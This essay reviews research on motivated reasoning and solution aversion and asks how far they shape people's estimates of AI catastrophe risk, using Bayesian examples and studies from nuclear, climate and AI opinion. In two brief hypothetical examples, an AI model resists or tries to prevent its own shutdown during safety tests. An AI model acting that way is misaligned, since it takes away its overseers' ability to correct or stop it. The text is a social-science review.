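The suspicion that risk estimates stand in for ideology is older than the debate about AI. In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, Rothman and Lichter (1987) compared the views of American leadership groups, including journalists, with those of scientists. Scientists who specialised in energy were much more confident than other groups that nuclear power was safe. Among the leadership groups, opposition to nuclear power was associated with left-wing politics and disaffection from American institutions. Rothman and Lichter concluded that nuclear safety was a surrogate issue, and that people expressed their objections to the economic and political order as fear of reactors.

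Their case combined two facts: fear of nuclear power followed ideology, and the people with the most relevant knowledge did not share it. Neither carries over easily to AI. Perceived risk from AI follows party and ideology weakly or not at all. Specialists are divided, and in Field's survey the people most familiar with the safety literature were more worried. Critics of high estimates can reply that AI safety researchers are the wrong specialists because they chose the field out of worry, but nuclear engineers may likewise have chosen theirs because they were not worried about nuclear power.

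Opinion on nuclear power also supports the risk-first claim. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that opinion on nuclear regulation has responded strongly to salient events, and they cite research on the worldwide fall in public acceptance after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The accident changed what people knew about reactors without changing their ideology. Ideology can still explain why one person fears reactors more than another, while an accident explains why both fear them more than they did the year before. A survey taken at a single moment captures only the differences between people, so it can make ideology look like the only cause even when people are also responding to evidence.

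## Motivated reasoning, and how to tell it from honest updating

Surveys record people's estimates but not how they reached them. Experiments can reveal more about that process, because the experimenter controls what evidence people see and can observe how they use it. Most experiments of this kind test for motivated reasoning.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as people being more likely to arrive at conclusions that they want to arrive at, a definition taken from a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Kunda thought that all reasoning has some motive, and distinguished the wish to be right from the wish to reach a particular answer. In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge described a common form of motivated reasoning called motivated scepticism, in which people fairly easily accept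 arguments that suit them and search for flaws in those that don't.

Both sides of the AI debate accuse each other of motivated reasoning. LeCun, for example, complains that safety researchers have an agenda. A commenter on *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, makes a similar charge against people who dismiss the danger.

Motivated reasoning can push estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe up or down. Few people want extinction, so wishful thinking should lower most people's estimates. But someone who has campaigned for a pause in AI development would look foolish if the danger turned out to be small, which gives them a motive to keep their estimate high. A campaigner with children may feel both pressures. Experimenters therefore have to predict the direction of the effect in advance, or any result will seem to confirm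 motivated reasoning.

### How honest people can drift apart

When two people read the same evidence and end up further apart, it is tempting to conclude that at least one of them is biased. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows why this doesn't follow. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

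Suppose a laboratory reports that its newest model tried to prevent its own shutdown, and Ann and Ben agree that such a report is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Ann starts at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. Her new odds are 3 to 99, or about 3%. Ben starts at 30%, or 3 to 7, and moves to 9 to 7, or about 56%. The gap between them has grown from 29 percentage points to 53, although they gave the report the same weight.

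A reassuring report with a likelihood ratio of one third would instead have moved Ann to 0.3% and Ben to 12.5%, shrinking the gap to 12 points. Whether honest people converge or diverge in percentage points depends on their starting probabilities and the direction of the evidence.

People can also honestly differ in how much they trust a source, and it can be correct for each of them to trust it more when it agrees with them. Suppose a source has a 50% chance of being reliable, meaning always right, and otherwise answers by coin toss. It announces that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone whose prior for catastrophe is 1% should now give only a 2% chance that the source is reliable, because they think a reliable source would very rarely say this. Someone whose prior is 90% should raise the chance that it is reliable to 64%. If the source had instead announced that there would be no catastrophe,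 these figures would have been 66% and 17%.

Motives are hard to detect partly because their effect on a belief can have the same mathematical form as the effect of evidence. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, models a person who wants to stay close to the belief that the evidence supports but also likes some beliefs more than others. If the evidence supports a probability qᵢ for possibility i, and vᵢ is how much the person likes believing in it, the person ends up with

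pᵢ = qᵢ exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(vⱼ).

Bayes' rule has the same form, with the likelihood of the evidence in place of exp(vᵢ), so a motive shifts a belief just as an extra piece of evidence would. If the evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe, a motive equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the estimate to 14%, and an equally strong motive in the other direction lowers it from 5% to 1.7%. Someone who sees only the final estimate can't tell whether a motive or more evidence shifted it.

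### What is wrong with the usual experiment

In a typical experiment, researchers recruit people from both sides of an issue and randomly give each a study that either supports their side or doesn't. Participants usually rate the study as more convincing when it supports their side, and the researchers conclude that politics has biased the participants' reasoning.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that random assignment does not justify this conclusion. A study unwelcome to someone's side usually contradicts what that person already believed, so the experiment changes more than the motive. As the example of the unreliable source shows, people with different beliefs should rate the study differently even without a motive to favor their side. James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised the same problem in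 2019 about research on climate change opinions.

The objection shows that ratings of this kind would look much the same whether or not people reason well. If an experiment found that supporters of a pause were unimpressed by reassuring papers about AI, and accelerationists by alarming ones, we would learn very little about how well either group reasons.

On his Cultural Cognition website, Kahan distinguishes politically motivated reasoning from confirmation bias. People with confirmation bias give more weight to evidence that fits their existing beliefs, while politically motivated reasoners give more weight to evidence that fits their group's position. Most people's beliefs match their group's position, so a good test case is someone who disagrees with their own side, such as an effective altruist who puts the risk at 1%. Confirmation bias would make this person dismiss an alarming study,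 while group loyalty would make them accept it. Such loyalty may be growing in the AI debate, which Field describes as turning tribal online, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

One way to avoid the problem is to measure everything that Bayes' rule requires and compare people's answers with the correct ones. Hill (2017) did this for political facts in *Learning Together Slowly*. People updated about 73% as far as the rule required. They learned almost perfectly from information that agreed with their prior beliefs, so they fell short mainly when information contradicted those beliefs. Hill calls the bias modest, and it could be confirmation bias as easily as motivated reasoning.

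### A test in which an unbiased person learns nothing

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, removed prior beliefs from the comparison. In 2018 about 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each question they gave their median, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true answer was above or below that number. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants judged how likely it was that True News had sent it.

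Participants had just said that "above" and "below" were equally likely, so neither message gave them any information about its source. This holds for any prior, because each message refers to the participant's own median. It also holds for people who generally react too little to evidence or cling to their existing beliefs, because the message contains no evidence about the source for them to react to.

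But participants did react, judging a message 9 percentage points more likely to be from True News when it favoured their party's view than when it went against it, even though accurate answers improved their chances of a cash bonus. The difference appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger for stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral facts, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people trusted welcome news too much and unwelcome news too little. A second experiment a year later gave the same results.

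Thaler also checked whether people were giving partisan answers only to show support for their party. Someone doing this would already have done so in the first guess, and would have no reason to shift it further after an uninformative message. Half of the participants could revise their guesses, and they followed messages more often when these favoured their party. This suggests that they actually believed the favourable messages more.

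A bias of 9 points per message could still matter a great deal if it accumulates. Average trust was 57%, with about 62% for welcome messages and about 53% for unwelcome ones. This is like multiplying the odds by 1.2 when the news is welcome and dividing them by 1.2 when it isn't. Suppose two people start with a p(doom) of 6%, one wanting the number to be high and the other wanting it to be low, and each reads ten worthless messages about AI. If every message has the effect that Thaler measured and nothing corrects the errors, the first will end up near 30% and the second near 1%.

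Ben and Ann might have reached those priors by honest study, or by ten small biased steps from the same starting point. Either way, they could then update perfectly on the laboratory's report, and an experiment that tested only that update would detect no bias. So evidence that a person updates honestly now does not show that motive had no influence on their present estimate.

### Party loyalty and arguing

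Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree a successful test of motivated reasoning has to manipulate the motive itself. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier attempts to do this with people, then repeats them on language models. In one of these, from 2014, participants read about an American energy law and where the parties stood on it. Those told they would later have to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more than those who weren't told. The warning gave them no information about the law, which makes this a cleaner test than the usual design. However, the study measured support for the law rather than belief in a fact.

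Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use the order in which people learn things to detect motivated reasoning. By Bayes' rule, a person who learns A and B should end up with the same belief whichever comes first. If learning A creates a motive that distorts how people read B, their final belief will depend on the order.

Their first experiment used real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Participants saw endorsements that came mainly from their own party or mainly from the other, either before or after they read reasons for and against the proposition. Endorsements had more than twice the influence of a favourable reason, and participants rated reasons that matched the endorsement as more persuasive. But endorsements had no more influence when participants saw them before the reasons.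 Participants therefore seem to have used their party's endorsements as information, which is sensible if they trust its judgement. A conventional study would have reported the first two results as signs of bias.

In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari dropped the endorsements and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. Among participants who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. The increase shows that knowing their side in advance changed what people took from the same material. The beliefs of those who knew their side in advance had begun to shift towards it while they were reading, and this shift accounted for about half of the increase.

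Little and Nunnari speculate that activists, politicians and other elites may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. This matters for p(doom) because nearly everyone whose estimate appears in newspapers also argues about AI in public. People who signed a call for a pause in 2023 and people who have since argued that regulation would severely damage the industry have both read every later result as advocates. If Little and Nunnari are right, the published estimates on both sides are more suspect than the answers the public gives to pollsters.

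The participants, however, received their side at random, while most people start arguing about AI because of something they already believe. The experiment shows that advocacy can bias how people read later evidence. But an advocate may have formed an honest estimate before arguing for it, and the arguing may then have made it harder to revise.

### The closest test on AI

None of these experiments was about AI. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested whether attitudes to AI and preferences for regulating it distort how people read evidence about it. They ran two preregistered online experiments on German adults, with 1,692 and 2,464 participants.

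Participants first answered questions about their attitudes to AI and about regulation. They then saw the results of a supposed scientific evaluation and had to say which of two procedures had performed better. One version, about applications for residents' parking permits, contained these numbers (the last column, which gives the answer away, did not appear):

| Who processed the application | Satisfied applicants | Dissatisfied applicants | Share satisfied |
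|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 | 83% |

The AI did better here, but the clerks have far more satisfied applicants in total, so only someone who compares proportions will see it. Other participants saw the same figures with the rows swapped, so that the clerks did better. A control group saw the labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B" instead. Attitudes to AI should not affect how people compare two unnamed municipalities, so any effect of those attitudes in this group would point to something other than motive, such as a link between liking AI and being good with numbers.

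The second experiment used the same method for the safety of self-driving cars and for predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend after early release. The table compares the results with those for the neutral labels. An answer is "welcome" if it fits the participant's earlier views.

| Case | Correct answers overall | General attitude to AI | Preference for stricter regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
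| Parking permits | 52% | About 20 points more correct when the answer was welcome, and over 20 points fewer when unwelcome | No significant effect |
| Self-driving cars | 66% | Similarly strong effect | Slight effect, doubtful because the control group also showed a slope |
| Reoffending | 61% | Fewer correct when unwelcome, no gain when welcome | Up to 15 points fewer correct when unwelcome, no gain when welcome |

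People's general attitude to AI affected how they read the figures in all three cases, but what they wanted the government to do about AI had a clear effect only in the reoffending case. Hemesath and Tepe suggest that attitudes have deeper emotional roots, and that views on regulation had not yet become strongly political. On its face, this finding counts against the policy-first claim and fits better with the idea that a general feeling about AI shapes both estimates and policy views.

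But the comparison is less fair than it looks, because Hemesath and Tepe measured attitudes much better than regulatory preferences. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely people's answers to a set of questions go together, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The positive and negative attitude scales scored 0.94 and 0.88, but the questions on regulation scored only 0.34, which means they hardly measured the same thing as each other. Hemesath and Tepe therefore used a single question, whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. Answers to a single question are noisy, and noise makes a real effect look smaller.

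They also repeated the analysis with a different question from the same set, whether each person should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves. The effects went in the expected direction and were considerably larger. In the reoffending case, people who strongly agreed were better at recognising that the AI had won and worse at recognising that the human experts had. So the conclusion that regulatory preferences matter little depends partly on the choice of question. (Someone could also want strict rules and still think that people should make up their own minds, so the second question is hardly a pure measure of opposition to regulation.)

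#### Guessing as an alternative explanation

The tables have a right answer whatever the reader believed beforehand, so the experiment seems to avoid the problem of prior beliefs, though perhaps not completely. In the parking-permit case, only 52% of participants answered correctly, barely better than chance, so many of them were probably guessing or misreading the figures.

People who can't work out an answer may sensibly guess based on what they expect. Suppose everyone guesses, and 70% of those who think AI generally works well guess that the AI did better. That group will be right 70% of the time when the AI did better and 30% of the time when it didn't, which is 20 points above and below chance. Hemesath and Tepe found an effect of about this size, yet nobody in the example has distorted any evidence. The attitude scale they used includes views on whether AI is useful and whether it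 makes errors, so it measures expectations as well as likes and dislikes.

The effect was about as strong for self-driving cars, where two-thirds of participants answered correctly, so fewer can have been guessing. The innocent explanation is therefore less likely to account for the whole effect. Asking participants, before they saw the table, how well they expected each procedure to perform would help separate expectation from motive.

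### From performance figures to p(doom)

A result about parking permits applies only partly to estimates of catastrophe. The most basic problem is that dislike of AI may have the opposite effect on how people treat evidence of its abilities. Participants who disliked AI were slow to see that it had performed well. But people with a high p(doom) usually think that AI is becoming extremely capable, and evidence that it outperforms psychiatrists supports their view. Someone who dislikes AI and wants a ban could therefore have one reason to reject the evidence and another to welcome it. The German experiment shows that feelings about AI can affect how people read data, but not whether those feelings raise or lower p(doom).

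A person estimating the probability of AI catastrophe has to combine many findings and arguments, with no agreed method and no known answer to check the estimate against. In a survey experiment on politicised issues such as climate change and public health, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) found that more complex topics produced more motivated reasoning (*Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*). If that pattern holds for AI, the bias should be worse for estimates of catastrophe than for simpler topics.

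Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, found that partisans can update against their own side when the evidence is unusually clear. A video about the "Partygate" scandal, over parties in the British government during the pandemic, came out unexpectedly during a national survey. Even the governing party's supporters then rated the government's performance lower. Onishi attributes this to clear evidence of serious misconduct and clear responsibility for it. Evidence about a future catastrophe is seldom that clear, although a large accident that was plainly the fault of an AI system might be.

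It is unclear how well expertise protects against motivated reasoning. *Bayesian or biased?*, an experiment on political beliefs, found little evidence that clever people are better at defending what they want to believe. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the unbiased answer. Cefala and colleagues likewise found that cognitive ability helped people accept facts that contradicted their positions, but on some topics it made motivated decisions more common. An AI researcher's intelligence is therefore some reason to trust their p(doom), though a weaker one if the researcher is also an advocate.

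No published experiment seems to measure motivated reasoning about AI catastrophe itself. In the nearest recent work, Liu and Moore (2025) ask whether people's existing beliefs about a topic affect how they judge what an AI system writes about it. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects follow political divisions in North America. This correlation is as ambiguous as those between estimated risk and policy views.

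Thaler's method could fill the gap with little change. It can test beliefs about the facts that people use as evidence for their p(doom), though not p(doom) itself, because nobody can yet send a message about extinction that is definitely true or false. An experimenter could ask supporters and opponents of a pause to guess in what share of safety tests a certain model resisted shutdown, and then tell each of them that the true figure was higher or lower than their guess. If supporters trusted "higher" more and opponents trusted "lower" more, differences in their priors could not explain the result.

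## Solution aversion: whether disliking the remedy lowers the estimated risk

Solution aversion makes a more precise prediction than any other form of the policy-first claim. It predicts that people who oppose a remedy will report a smaller danger when the evidence they read is paired with that remedy than when the same evidence is paired with a different one. If randomly assigned groups of opponents differ in this way, the evidence can't be the reason. Their earlier beliefs, which Tappin and colleagues saw as the flaw in the usual experiments, can't be the reason either, because random assignment makes the groups alike in those beliefs on average.

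Under the threshold formula, disliking a remedy should not change the estimated risk. Someone who hates a worldwide ban on advanced AI has a reason to assign it a high cost, and someone who thinks governments could never enforce it has a reason to expect little benefit, but neither has a reason to change p, the probability of catastrophe. Under solution aversion, an opponent of the ban who would otherwise say 20% says 2%, which makes voting against the ban much easier to defend.

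### Climate, air pollution and crime

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, asked why Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. They suspected that Republicans felt more threatened by the usual remedies than by climate change itself. They ran a correlational study and then three experiments, on climate change, air pollution and crime. Their university's press release (*Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, Duke Today) lists samples of 120 to 188 people.

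Correlations alone could not have shown whether disliking a remedy lowers the estimated risk. In a survey by Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), belief in climate change explained about 15% of the variation in support for a climate policy among Democrats and about 40% among Republicans. They acknowledge that opposition to the policies could be lowering belief in climate change, which would produce the same pattern.

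In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the 21st century. They then evaluated either a form of government regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market policy, such as one relying on innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation expected temperatures to rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market policy. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' expectations.

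The Bangor Daily News column *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) gives a wider gap, 17% against 64%, and presents the figures as agreement with the UN's climate science panel. In Campbell and Kay's paper, those figures are the shares of Republicans who thought climate change was real, caused by humans and fixable. The figures for the temperature forecast are 22% and 55%.

The gap in temperature forecasts also comes from very few people. The paper's test statistics imply that about 18 Republicans read about regulation and about 22 read about the market, so the percentages represent roughly 4 and 12 people, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to about 61 percentage points. If one of those 12 people had answered differently, the result would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

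If participants had been forecasting what each policy would achieve, their estimates should have moved in the opposite direction. People who expect governments to adopt a remedy, and expect it to work, should forecast less harm. A Republican who believes in green technology and thinks carbon taxes are useless should therefore expect less warming after reading about the technology, but these Republicans expected more.

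Distrust of the messenger is harder to rule out. A reader who thinks the warning and the carbon tax come from the same people may conclude that those people are political opponents, and trust the warning less. This can be reasonable even for someone with no preference about what to believe. *Controversy matters* reports an experiment on this possibility, in which participants read an op-ed by a scientist, Dr Wilson, on the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions gave only the dangers, some added a call for laws that would warn the public, and some added a call for regulation. The experiment measured Dr Wilson's credibility, not how large participants thought the danger was. If calling for regulation makes a scientist less credible, part of what looks like aversion to a remedy is distrust of whoever recommends it.

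Campbell and Kay's experiment on air pollution that harms the lungs also suggested that popular environmental remedies clash with Republicans' values. In their crime experiment, which reversed the politics, supporters of gun control played down how common violent home break-ins are when the proposed remedy was looser rather than tighter gun laws. This result is probably the most useful one for the dispute over p(doom), where each side accuses the other of bias, because it suggests that solution aversion isn't limited to conservatives.

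### Geoengineering as the remedy

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, described in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* and published in 2015 as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*. They recruited about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the environment on a large scale to offset climate change, for example by removing carbon dioxide from the air or reflecting sunlight away.

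Everyone read the same scientific article, which Kahan and colleagues had assembled from real papers. It warned that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere for longer than scientists had thought, so that the planned limits on emissions would not prevent flooded coasts and severe droughts. Before reading it, each participant saw one of three news stories:

- scientists respond to the article by calling for an even lower ceiling on carbon dioxide;
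- scientists respond by calling for more investment in geoengineering;
- a town makes property developers pay for traffic lights (the control group).

Kahan and colleagues expected the geoengineering story to appeal to people with hierarchical and individualist values, because it presents technology as a way past the limits on industry. These people rated the article 0.17 standard deviations more valid after that story than after the one about a lower ceiling, while people with egalitarian and communitarian values rated it 0.20 less valid. The gap between the two groups was therefore 0.37 standard deviations narrower after the geoengineering story.

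However, that gap was in how much people trusted one article. Kahan and colleagues also measured how dangerous people thought climate change was, and the gap between the two groups on that question did not vary significantly with the story they read. The clearest sign of an effect on perceived danger was that hierarchical people dismissed the danger more after reading about the lower ceiling than after reading about traffic lights. This weaker result is more relevant to P(doom), which is also a judgement about a danger.

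The control group also changes how the experiment should be interpreted. The groups were about as far apart after the geoengineering story as after the control story about traffic lights, which offered no remedy, so geoengineering did not bring them closer together. In the United States, the call for a lower ceiling drove them further apart.

The stories also differed in their pictures. The story about the ceiling showed smokestacks and women from India under a "Save the Climate" banner, while the other showed carbon scrubbers in a mountain wilderness. The pictures may explain part of the effect, and Kahan and colleagues chose them to strengthen the cultural message.

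Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objects that the geoengineering story misrepresented scientific opinion. The study's abstract describes geoengineering as a supplement to emission limits, but the scientists in the story recommended it as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. This is a serious objection to using such stories to inform the public. It matters less for the causal question, because an experiment that uses a misleading story can still show that a remedy affects how people judge evidence.

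### Later tests and the size of the effect

*Not My Pandemic* applied Campbell and Kay's design to COVID-19 in September 2020. The researchers recruited 611 Americans online and kept the 438 who finished the survey and passed its attention checks. Participants watched a one-minute video that stressed either strict government policies or market competition as the way to deal with the pandemic. Both videos ended with the same expert forecasts that 280,000 Americans would have died by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimate for each case.

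Participants gave one forecast assuming that people followed the guidelines and another assuming that they did not. This was an improvement because participants no longer had to guess whether the public would comply. Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video than after the government video, but only when assuming compliance. Strong supporters of free markets showed the same pattern, but only when assuming noncompliance. Liberals' estimates did not differ significantly between the videos. The effect appeared in the predicted direction in two of four tests, and nothing in the theory explains why ideology should matter in one case and support for markets in the other.

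Two larger studies found no sign of related effects, though neither varied the remedy. Stoetzer and Zimmermann's *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* examined whether people deny climate change to excuse their own emissions. They fixed their methods in advance, surveyed 4,000 US adults and found no evidence that motivated reasoning explains denial. Wanting to excuse one's emissions is different from disliking a tax, but the result is a reason not to assume that people hold a belief because it is convenient.

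*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* compares how liberals and conservatives in 60 countries responded to 11 interventions on climate change. Among its 51,224 participants, liberals believed in climate change more than conservatives did, by 0.29 standard deviations, but there was no significant evidence that the interventions affected the two groups' beliefs differently. If conservatives resisted every reminder of a problem whose remedies they dislike, the interventions should have changed their beliefs less than liberals'.

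Direct tests give different estimates of the size of solution aversion. On the usual conversion, Campbell and Kay's 22% and 55% differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, more than four times the 0.17 that Kahan and colleagues found among hierarchical individualists. The studies measured different outcomes, which may explain some of the gap. But small experiments tend to exaggerate effects when journals prefer significant results, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

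For a rough estimate of how such effects would change p(doom), suppose the median estimate is 5% and an estimate one standard deviation higher, measured in log odds, is 28%. An effect of 0.17 standard deviations would then lower an estimate of 5% to 3.6%, and one of 0.8 would lower it to about 1%. Even the larger effect is far too small to explain the gap between Hinton's 10–20% and LeCun's figure of under 0.01%, but it could matter a good deal to someone whose estimate is close to a measure's threshold. People who have argued about a remedy for years may well react to it more strongly than participants who have just read one page.

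### When people like the remedy

If disliking a remedy can lower someone's estimate of the risk, liking one could raise it. Someone who already wants to break up the large technology companies gains a powerful argument if those companies might kill everyone, and so has a motive to believe in a high p(doom) before reading any of the research.

These two effects are hard to tell apart in the crime experiment. According to Duke Today, supporters of gun control played down break-ins when the remedy was looser gun laws. Bangor Daily News describes liberals as more concerned about intruders when the remedy was gun control. Both descriptions fit the same difference between two groups. Only a third group that read about no remedy could show whether the unwelcome remedy lowered concern or the welcome one raised it.

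There is little evidence that liking a remedy raises estimates of the risk. In Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, Democrats did not expect more warming when the remedy was regulation than when it was green technology, but they may have liked both remedies equally. In the geoengineering experiment, egalitarians trusted the article more when it came with a lower ceiling on carbon dioxide than when it came with geoengineering. This could be because they approved of the ceiling or because they disliked geoengineering.

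An average can hide both effects when they occur together. The article's average validity rating barely differed between the three stories because the two groups moved in opposite directions. Similarly, warnings about AI that come with a call for a moratorium could raise the risk estimates of people who want one and lower those of people who don't. A poll that reported only the median p(doom) would then show no change.

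### Whether the result carries over to AI

No published experiment appears to have attached different remedies to the same account of AI catastrophe and then asked people how likely it is. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment varied the remedy, but participants chose between policies and did not estimate a danger. The case for solution aversion about AI is therefore an argument by analogy:

1. People know the main remedies for climate change, and they know the main remedies for AI catastrophe.
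2. In both cases the remedies divide people by ideology.
3. In both cases people connect the danger with the remedies, so that admitting the danger seems to mean accepting them.
4. Disliking the remedies lowers some people's estimates of the danger from climate change.
5. So it probably lowers some people's estimates of the danger from AI.

Most people have heard of carbon taxes and emission limits, but they probably don't know much about remedies for AI catastrophe. Bullock and colleagues drew the slowdowns and bans in their questions partly from popular discussion and partly from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposed moratorium on artificial consciousness. Because the questionnaire listed these remedies, respondents' ratings don't show that they would have thought of any unprompted. In the German survey, fewer than a quarter of respondents had heard of the European Union's AI regulation.

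Ideology also divides people less over AI than over climate change, although American Democrats want more AI regulation than Republicans do. A Republican who reads about a carbon tax knows which party favors it, but a proposal to license large AI models is much less clearly associated with either party.

People also seem to connect AI's dangers only loosely with particular remedies. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, seeing AI as risky strengthened the preference for safety over innovation, but it had less effect on whether people wanted governments or companies to regulate AI, and on whether they wanted regulation to be national or international. If the public associated AI's dangers with government control in particular, support for government control would probably rise more clearly with perceived risk.

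The analogy is better for people who publish their p(doom). They know the proposed remedies in detail and disagree sharply about them, even if not along party lines. They also know that advocates of a treaty can cite a high estimate, as they have cited Bengio's and Amodei's. But none of the experiments on solution aversion included specialists in the danger being studied.

Participants in the climate experiment also had a scientific forecast to accept or reject, so Campbell and Kay could treat a lower answer as a departure from the science. AI researchers have no agreed figure. Even if a proposed ban lowered p(doom) among experts or the public, that alone would not show whether the ban had made them too complacent or the alternative had left them too alarmed.

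Amodei's estimate suggests that someone can dislike a remedy and still consider the risk high. A halt to AI development would stop his company's main business, yet he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%. Any aversion he feels to a halt may have lowered that figure, but it is still at least a thousand times as high as LeCun's.

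## Whether a changed estimate changes policy support

If people base their policy views partly on how likely they think a catastrophe is, changing that estimate should change their support for a policy. The experiments on motivated reasoning and solution aversion tested the reverse, whether policy preferences affect beliefs about risk. Both could be true, so the claim that risk estimates affect policy views has to be tested separately.

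How much support should change depends on the policy. Under the threshold formula, a person should back a measure when their probability exceeds its threshold, so a new estimate should change their support only if it moves them across the threshold. For example, in a group of 100 people, 20 might put the risk at 0.1%, 30 at 2%, 30 at 10% and 20 at 40%. If a convincing report doubles everyone's odds, the four estimates rise to about 0.2%, 4%, 18% and 57%. Support for a measure with a threshold of 3% then rises from 50 people to 80. Support for a cheap measure with a threshold of 0.5% stays at 80, and support for an expensive one with a threshold of 25% stays at 20.

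All 100 people base their policy views on their estimates in each of these cases. So if an experiment changes respondents' estimates but not their support, the result counts against the risk-first claim only if many of them started near the threshold.

### An audience before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closest to testing this on p(doom) itself. At Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction, summarising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be better placed to interpret human values because they learn from human data. The audience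 then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Fifty-four people chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Kestin and Soares record this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the typical change look larger than it was.

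People who knew less about the subject moved more (the table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it):

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One would expect this if the arguments themselves persuaded people, since those who already knew them had little to learn. But newcomers may also defer more readily to a confident speaker, and the fall among experts comes from two people.

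Attendees also said whether they agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The wording comes from a 2023 Center for AI Safety statement. Agreement rose from 93% (83 people) to 96% (85 people). Only six people had not agreed at first, so a large rise was impossible. Strong agreement had more room to grow and rose from 73% (65 people) to 85% (76 people).

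Estimates and priorities therefore rose together, as the risk-first claim predicts. However, the priority question doesn't specify a measure or its downsides. Someone can agree with it and want a treaty, more money for research, or none of the laws proposed so far. Even a person at 2% could reasonably rank AI with pandemics, so nearly all participants' estimates were probably high enough to justify agreeing from the start. A rise from 50% to 70% would matter for a measure with downsides so large that the threshold for supporting it lies between those figures, but nobody asked about one. Kestin and Soares report that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29), but they don't report the more relevant correlation, between estimates and priorities.

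The event also had no comparison group that heard a different talk. People chose to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and they arrived with unusually high estimates. People who see the same questions again after an hour-long talk can guess which answers the speaker hopes for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymity reduces the pressure to give those answers but doesn't remove it. Soares both tried to persuade the audience and, with Kestin, reported how well it had worked. Forty more people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the matched answers exaggerate the effect.

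### Randomised messages

Two large experiments used random assignment, which provides the missing comparison group, to test messages about dangers much milder than extinction. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to groups that read a short text about AI's effect on the environment. Participants given the positive text read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by far more if combined with efficiency policies and cleaner power. Those given the negative text read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Some participants were told that the information came from a scientist and others that it came from the news, which made almost no difference.

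Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the differences from the control group.

| Text | Belief that AI helps the environment | Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.5 | −4.2 | +15.4 |
| Negative | −29.4 | +5.4 | −6.3 |

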